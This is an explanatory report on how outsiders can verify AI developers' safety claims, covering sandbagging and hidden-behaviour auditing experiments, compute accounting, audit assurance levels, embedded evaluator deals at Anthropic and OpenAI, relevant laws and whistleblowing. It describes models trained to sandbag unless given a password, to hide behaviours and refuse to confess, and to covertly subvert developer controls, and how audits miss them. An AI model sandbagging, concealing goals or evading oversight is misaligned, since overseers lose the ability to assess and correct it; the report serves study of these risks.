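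Auditors did much worse in a later game that included innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability. Sandbagging could make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but they had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

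The auditors had 160 person-hours to study the five models' answers and internal activity, and classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged the other three. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the results show that a determined developer could fool competent inspectors who have extensive access.

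One encouraging result was that training an underperforming model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability. This sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so it could not reliably identify those that had. An inspector who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need to identify them, and can train every model this way and use the higher of its scores before and after. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform until given a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being trained to.

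Automated auditors allow much larger experiments. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

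| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus many answers whose opening words another model chose | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus many pieces of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

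Tools that examined or altered the models' internal activity helped the auditor less than tools that supplied a wide variety of prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes used a tool too little or couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise. The method used to plant the behaviour mattered even more than the choice of tool. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It did much worse on models that had learned from example conversations, and when those models had been trained more strongly not to confess, even the best tools were little better than conversation alone. An insider planting a secret loyalty would presumably choose a method that is hard to detect.

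Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none. A more capable auditor might also do better. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose also that an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. That is useful evidence, but far weaker than the evidence a matching hash gives about which weights are running.

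The experiments also suggest what access to request. The training data seemed to matter most in the early game, while the auditor in AuditBench had no such data and got modest results even with access to the models' internal activity. Weights and a hash may therefore be much less useful to an inspector than records of how the developer trained the model.

### Finding systems that nobody declared

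Every method so far starts with a system that the developer has pointed out. The developer can show that this system runs as described by producing evidence about one machine or one program, but to show that it has no other system, it has to account for every place where another could be. For example, a server's attestation covers only its own software, so it wouldn't reveal a second server in another building running an untested model.

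An outsider can narrow the search by starting with the hardware. Training and running advanced models requires specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Compute accounting uses this fact to track all of a developer's computing power:

1. Inspectors establish how many chips the developer has and where they are.
2. The developer keeps a register of what each chip does.
3. Inspectors check that the entries are true.
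4. They calculate whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for the activity they want to rule out.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors verify how 68 million of those hours were used. If training a new frontier model takes 20 million chip-hours, the 4 million unverified hours are too few to have trained one that month. Over five months, they could add up to enough, so the inspectors have to keep a running total.

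The same calculation would not reveal smaller breaches. Running an untested model for a few senior staff on eight chips all month would take 5,760 chip-hours, less than 0.01% of the total. Compute accounting could help to verify a promise not to train a larger model, but it would hardly help with a promise that staff never use a model before the safety board approves it.

Checking the register is the hardest step. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its work without special tools. Scher and Thiergart think that measuring electricity use, for example, probably wouldn't reveal what a chip was doing if its owner wanted to hide it. They also discuss having inspectors repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether they get the same results. If a register has 1,000 entries and ten are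 false, repeating 100 chosen at random gives about a 65% chance of catching at least one false entry.

Proposed proofs of training extend this idea. While training a model, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, along with the data and code it used between one copy and the next. An inspector picks a copy, repeats the training steps and checks that she arrives at the next one. If she gets a match for enough of the copies, she has good evidence that the declared data produced the final model. The match won't be exact, because small rounding differences between chips accumulate, so she has to decide how much difference to accept.

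She would also need access to the developer's data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but acknowledge that building one would be very hard. Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but they are currently far too slow for training a frontier model.

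Even a perfect register covers only the chips inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart consider it more reliable to follow chips from the factory than to search for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras now, if developers let them in. A less intrusive plan is to check each chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Each chip would have to hold a secret key that its owner can't extract, and TEE.fail defeated that kind of protection in current processors.

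Spreading a training run over several sites could also make each site look too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for instance, could communicate freely with each other but have only a slow link to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for large-scale training with other groups. They believe existing technology could do this with minor modifications. They also estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

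Most of the other methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart were considering agreements between hostile states, which would have enormous resources for cheating, so some methods might be good enough sooner for a national regulator checking a company. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks confidential computing, the technology behind attestation on Nvidia's recent chips, can already verify some less sensitive work on a limited scale. For the most sensitive work, it expects a scalable system may take a few years of intense effort to build.

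## What outside auditors can establish, and what they are allowed to see

To check whether a safety board heard about a release in time, and whether its members felt free to refuse it, someone has to read the company's records and question its staff. A chip cannot verify either one. Financial auditors have done similar work for more than a century, and much of their method would suit AI developers. How much of it an outside auditor can use depends on what the developer agrees to show them.

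### How an auditor checks a claim about the organisation

Suppose a developer claims that its safety board approves every release. An auditor reads the organisation chart and the board's written powers, then compares them with the records of the board's decisions. If the board can veto releases, she would expect the minutes to show some vetoes, or at least some delays or requests for another test. If the board approved all 40 of the year's releases, each within an hour of receiving the papers, somebody else was probably making the decisions.

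The auditor then follows one release, which she should choose herself, from the first test to publication. Auditors call this a walkthrough. She collects the test results, the report the board received, the board's approval and the log of the software that published the model. If the software published the model on 3 March and the board approved it on 5 March, the release did not depend on the approval. The hash of the model the board approved should also match the hash of the published model, because otherwise the board approved a different model from the one customers got.

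A walkthrough shows only that the process worked once. To find out how often it fails, an auditor takes a random sample. If three of the year's 60 releases skipped the board, checking ten gives her a 43% chance of finding at least one of them, and checking 20 gives her a 71% chance. With only 60 releases, she might as well check them all, but she would have to sample a log with millions of entries.

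If an auditor samples from the board's approvals and looks for the matching releases, she will find only releases that the board approved. To find unapproved releases, she has to sample from the models running on the company's servers and look for an approval for each. Financial auditors do the same with sales. They start from the accounts to check that the recorded sales took place, and from the delivery notes to check that no sale is missing from the accounts.

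Gaps in the records are also evidence, for example if the minutes jump from meeting 14 to meeting 16, or if staff discussed an accident in emails but nobody entered it in the incident register. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they pointed out gaps in the data, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

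Records contain only what people wrote down. If a vice-president tells an engineer in a corridor to publish a model early, the instruction won't appear in any minutes, so the auditor also has to interview staff. She should see them separately, before they can agree on a story, and ask what happened at the last release instead of whether they follow the procedure. An engineer might reply that the team usually starts publishing while it waits for the board, without realising that this contradicts what the company tells the public.

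The auditor also needs to choose whom she interviews. Suppose 200 employees work on releases and ten of them know how to bypass the board. If she picks 20 of the 200 at random, there is a 66% chance that she meets at least one of the ten, though that person may not tell her. If the company picks the 20, it can make sure she meets none of the ten.

### When a correct finding misleads

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

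- The auditor examines the company's best-known model while a riskier one runs elsewhere, such as an internal research model or a version made for one customer.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that carries out long series of actions.
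- The public product is well protected, but the servers that store the model weights are not.

Miles Brundage, who also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims, now works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI developers. He and his co-authors want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. They also want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an audit of a release process would expire when the company replaced the release software.

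### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusions. The level does not depend on whether those conclusions are favourable to the company, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | What the auditor can use | Duration | Readiness, as of January 2026 | What she could miss |
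|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Questions put to several versions of one model, an organisation chart, written statements by the company, interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months | Possible already | False statements that the staff she meets repeat, and anything outside the audited system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to the internals of key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use and of decisions, interviews across departments | Months at least | Expected by the middle of 2026 | Deliberate fraud |
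| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, detailed logs, compute accounting, authority to examine any area of concern | Several years | Not yet feasible | Deception by several parties acting together |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, with a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Continuous | Not yet feasible | Very little, if it works as designed |

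At the first level, the auditor takes much of what the company tells her at face value. She relies on written representations, which are formal statements of fact by company staff. If the head of security signs a statement that every release needs two approvals, the auditor can ask a few senior people whether that is right. If they all believe the same mistaken document, or have agreed to lie, she will report the claim as true.

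An AAL-2 auditor checks more of this for herself. She repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described, compares the audited model's answers with the public model's, and reads release checklists and records of who escalated a concern to whom. She looks for sandbagging and interviews safety, security, policy and product staff to compare what they do with what the policy requires. Brundage and colleagues think auditors at the first two levels may find honest errors but are less likely to find intentional deception.

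At the third level, an auditor stays for years and can follow up anything that worries her. She can catch one dishonest manager by comparing his account with logs that somebody else keeps. But if the manager, the people who keep the logs and the staff she interviews are all taking part in the deception, their evidence will be consistent. Only the fourth level is designed to rule out significant deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to the assurance that a treaty between states would need. This level would depend on technical methods such as compute accounting, most of which are not ready.

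An example with invented numbers illustrates how the levels differ. Suppose an outsider thinks there is an 80% chance that a claim about a release process is true, and an auditor at any level would confirm a true claim 95% of the time. An AAL-1 auditor relies so heavily on the company's word that she would also confirm a false claim 70% of the time, so her approval raises the outsider's confidence only to 84%. An AAL-2 auditor who confirms only 20% of false claims raises it to 95%. But if the false claims are organised lies, and she confirms 60% of those, her approval raises it only to 86%.

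Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced few. Audits cost more at each level because the auditor takes less for granted and needs more of everyone's time. Even if every leading developer followed these recommendations, outsiders would have to assume that nobody was organising a deception. That is a large assumption, but the audits would still be worth having because many false claims are honest mistakes. A competent auditor with access to the network might have found the misconfiguration that let OpenAI's model past its barriers.

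The authors include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI has since admitted as assessors. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit from more demand for it. They expect auditors to cooperate with the company and let it fix problems before the report appears. This is good for safety, but the report may then describe a process that the company repaired only because the auditor was there.

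### The promise of employee-level access

Outside testers had mostly examined finished models shortly before release. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed evaluators who would work inside developers, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. According to The Indian Express, Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

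Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says this access would let evaluators watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. This would cover most of what an auditor needs to check a safety board's veto.

An employee also learns things she never asked about. She may overhear that a test failed, or find an old message about a shortcut while searching for something else. An outside auditor can read only the documents on an approved list, and those may leave out an embarrassing fact because someone was dishonest or because nobody saw that it mattered.

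Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that embedding evaluators also suits developers, because the evaluators can see sensitive material under stronger security controls. They recommend that developers start at once with three subjects: how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they do what their developers intend. They say evaluators should have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They also recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

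Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around developers' own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This makes a vague report less likely, because the evaluator has to reach a conclusion about each claim. But whoever writes the list of claims largely determines what the evaluator examines. If a developer makes claims about its models but none about its executives, the findings will cover only its models. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little effect on decisions.

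### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may work with other developers and that Anthropic may add other evaluators.

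Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but thinks governments or a pooled fund should pay in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted evaluators that no AI developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with developers, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings.

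Accenture has difficulty meeting the condition about other business. It helps companies and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. If its evaluators published a damaging report, some of those clients might stop using Claude. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice as an advantage. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, which might ruin a small research group with only one contract.

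When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that the details of embedded evaluation were unsettled, including what evaluators should see and how they should report. Its pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees was therefore about future conduct. An outsider could verify that Anthropic had hired Accenture, but not that Accenture's evaluators had that access.

### OpenAI's four agreements

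OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a separate arrangement for each, along with general rules on staff interviews, publication, disputes and conflicts of interest. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors may receive source code, training data, technical documentation and versions of models saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs.

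| Assessor | Subject | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Paid | Two public reports, after redaction |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | Public findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Unpaid, but may accept computing credits | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
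| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Paid | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) gives the details of payment and reports that the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt OpenAI's releases, will see full reports and can speak to the assessors directly. This arrangement is valuable because the committee would otherwise depend on the company's managers for information, and because the assessors can tell it things that they can't publish.

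Apollo has published the most detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to the commentator thezvi, who quotes the terms at length, they will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
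3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

These claims are specific enough to be disproved, which is an improvement on an "extremely high bar". The third is the hardest to confirm, because it covers everything OpenAI's models have done inside the company. Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. One clear attempt would disprove the claim, but if Apollo finds nothing in the agreed periods, readers will learn little about the rest.

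OpenAI may also withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may describe the limits of its access and explain how they affect its conclusions, a practice it calls "meta-transparency".

METR will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the selected training run, and OpenAI will give it samples of the model's saved versions and behaviour, and of the monitoring records. The two also plan to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems, but had not agreed on the scope when OpenAI announced the programme. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed in October.

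Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks. A second, of about eight weeks in early 2027, is meant to cover how test results influence decisions to release a model. The second assessment comes closest of all the announced work to checking whether anyone at OpenAI acts on its safety test results, but so far the two sides have only said they intend to do it.

Goodfire looks more like a contractor. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training, correct unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that its founders value their independence, but a company that helps fix a system has some interest in reporting that the system works.

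### Whether the agreements match the pledge

Critics who say the programme breaks Altman's promise of "employee-like access" object to the limits on talking to employees as well as the lack of access to internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only to employees on an approved list, and if anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She thinks such conversations matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

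Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. It contrasts METR's terms with the view METR published in October, that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He thinks embedded auditing will achieve its aims only if auditors get real employee-level access instead of being hired for a specific job.

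OpenAI replies that standards are lacking, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. The company calls the programme a first phase.

Even without a standard, these terms are not employee-like in any ordinary sense, since most employees can speak to colleagues without involving the company first. A stronger, more modest defence is that OpenAI has let credible researchers examine serious questions, with an explicit right to describe the limits on their work. Even thezvi, who concludes that the programme falls well short of the pledge, welcomed it and thought the assessors were well chosen.

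He also criticises the four assessments because none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and keeps its promises. They cover only the behaviour of models and the quality of tests. For verifying commitments, this gap matters more than access to messages. If two engineers and a vice-president could publish a model without the committee's knowledge, all four assessors might do excellent work without discovering it, because nobody has asked them to look.

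Apollo's access to training data and saved models goes beyond AAL-1. The programme offers less access to the organisation than AAL-2, which would include records of how the company makes decisions and interviews across its departments. OpenAI's announcement therefore gives outsiders some reason to expect better evidence about its models, but almost no reason to expect better evidence about who can overrule the committee.

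### Who controls the report

Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators control over what they publish. But The Indian Express cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control themselves. One of the two said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on three days later.

Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them until they have a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

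The companies' main reason for confidentiality is reasonable: an evaluator who has spent months inside a developer knows things that a rival would pay for, and may go to work for that rival next. The companies talked about having employees observe the evaluators at work, and about barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but an engineer is less likely to admit to a shortcut while a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't tell whether its problems are unusual.

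The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a developer's training method may be its most valuable secret and also the reason its model learned to deceive people. The developer could then remove that information simply to protect the secret, and readers would still lose the evidence they needed.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a passage of evidence would damage the developer. If the developer redacts 60% of damaging passages and 15% of harmless ones, finding the passage blacked out should raise her estimate to 50%. If it redacts both kinds equally often, she learns nothing from the redaction. Apollo's agreement forbids redactions made only to hide bad news, which is meant to make the two rates equal. But she can't see these rates from outside, so she can't know which case applies.

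When OpenAI removes the evidence but leaves the conclusion, readers can no longer check the reasoning. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions helps, because "We reached this view from records we cannot publish" is more informative than a confident conclusion with no stated basis. Readers still have to rely heavily on Apollo's independence and judgement.

Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If it has no such logs, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but it cannot publish the engineer's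 account.

This rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken or hold grudges, and a responsible auditor would look for support before publishing a serious accusation. But it also lets the company veto evidence that exists only in people's memories, where evidence of a secret instruction is most likely to be. Refused attestations in Apollo's reports are therefore worth looking for. Six refusals on the same subject would be a good reason to ask what happened, though a single one may mean only that an employee was wrong.

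### Payment and other kinds of dependence

Tirole's model suggests someone other than the developer should hire the checker and set his pay. METR comes closest to this. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

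An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about this. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies and offered them a "silent exit option". If companies can withdraw without anyone knowing, published reports will tend to come from those that expected to do well.

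METR stands by the conclusions of that report, and its choices may have been sensible, because the public could end up knowing less if a harsher report led every developer to refuse the next assessment. But readers should take METR's restraint into account, and they can because METR has been open about it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

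A pooled fund would only partly protect evaluators' independence. If developers had to pay into a fund and an independent body chose the evaluators, a developer couldn't reward a favourable report with another contract, but it could still punish a critical one by admitting the evaluators to fewer meetings. Evaluators therefore need both independent funding and a right of access that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

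Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between developers and auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to be strict even at the risk of angering a client.

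The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, sees a more limited role for outsiders. It accepts that third parties can usefully confirm whether a developer carried out its assessments properly and drew well-supported conclusions. But it describes developers as bringing in assessors at the times, and for the depth of review, most likely to produce meaningful results. A developer that chooses the timing and depth can use that choice to avoid a bad result, so auditors need the authority to investigate problems they did not expect.

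### What the law requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the single-page accord does not specify how the evaluations should work. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI cites its agreements with the four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. It probably has a good case, because the commitments contain so little detail that they are easy to meet.

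The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders much firmer powers, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through its normal interface or by other technical means, and this can include access to the source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

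Under these powers, the developer cannot choose its evaluator, and no contract lets it veto the conclusions. But the powers mainly cover models and compliance with the act. An expert the Commission appoints to evaluate a model might not interview staff about who can overrule a safety committee, and the inquiry may not cover a voluntary promise that goes further than the act.

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. As passed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It gives outside auditors no right of entry, but it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

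This is close to the ban on lying that Grossman thought sufficient, but outsiders cannot check a developer's statements as easily as the buyer in Grossman's example can count apples. The law would work much better alongside regular audits, which could uncover the false statements it punishes.

Lawsuits can also compel evidence, but usually after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If the case goes forward, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, including those not on any assessor's approved list.

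## Employees as witnesses

A court usually questions a company's employees only after something has gone wrong. Until then, outsiders depend on staff who come forward voluntarily. A developer also relies on such staff when it claims that secret coordination would be hard, because the claim assumes that a colleague who saw insiders defeating a mechanism would expose them. For that to happen, at least one employee must be able to notice what the insiders are doing, recognise it as a breach, and report it to someone the executives don't control without losing her career or savings.

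Suppose 40 people can read the record of changes to the release software. Each has a 50% chance of noticing an edit that bypasses the safety board, a 40% chance of understanding what it means, a 50% chance of knowing whom to tell and a 20% chance of being willing to tell them. Each person then has a 2% chance of exposing the breach. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is about 55%, and doubling any one of the four figures raises it to about 80%. But if the company never told its engineers about the board's veto, all 40 have almost no chance of understanding the edit, and raising the other three figures barely increases the chance of exposure.

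### Checking the four conditions

The list of permissions shows who could notice a breach, and an auditor can run a drill to test whether they would. With the safety board's agreement, she has an engineer make a harmless unapproved edit and counts how many of the 40 report it, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. The auditor must keep her own list of drills, or an executive could pass off a real breach as a drill.

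To find out whether staff would recognise a breach, a verifier can give a random sample of them short descriptions of releases and ask which ones break the company's public commitments. In one description, a senior manager should say that the lawyers have approved an exception, because an employee who believes this wouldn't recognise the breach and so couldn't report it. Murati testified that Altman once told her something like this.

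Employment contracts show whom staff may talk to, and a test message to the company's hotline shows who reads it. Both matter because a warning can easily get no further than the people it is about. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from a letter by 20 House Democrats. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the letter, which cites The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to be fast for the models to ship on time. The lawmakers add that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

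The last condition is the hardest to check. An auditor can compare the pay, promotions and departures of everyone who reported a concern with those of similar colleagues over the following two years. Few people report anything, so the comparison will be rough. The auditor can also find out whose shares the company could cancel and whose visa requires them to leave the country if they lose their job.

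### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Much of their pay had been in equity, and OpenAI warned in the exit papers that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these terms in Vox that month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, was one of the few people who could speak freely, because he had refused to sign. He expected his refusal to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. But The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board members accuse CEO Sam Altman* points out that he had signed contracts that allowed the company to do so. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about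 the clause, since executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them.

Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to waive their right to rewards for reporting to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policies protected staff who made lawful disclosures.

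The agreements changed what outsiders could infer from former employees' silence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has secretly bypassed its safety board, and that ten former employees would know if it had. If each would then have a 30% chance of speaking up, the silence of all ten lowers her estimate to 0.7%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 3%, their silence lowers her estimate only to about 16%. Because the agreement was secret, she would have estimated 0.7% when she should have estimated about 16%. An outsider who wants to rely on the silence of former staff therefore needs to see what they signed, including any private settlements.

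Some employees were still afraid to speak openly after the clause was removed. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements. Several OpenAI employees signed it anonymously because they feared reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024).

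### The dismissals of October 2026

The dispute over Korbak, Balesni and Wang started with a leak. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers care about this because a model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to see what it is trying to do. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

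The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, that security staff then called in several employees and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. It also reported that some of them had set their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 pm and dismissed them.

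Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, so his work involved talking to Greenblatt. Balesni was trying to persuade developers not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the idea with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

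The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes both. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive immediately. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

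OpenAI announced the dismissals on 1 October, saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports. It later told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a 9 October statement in which OpenAI's research leaders deny that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

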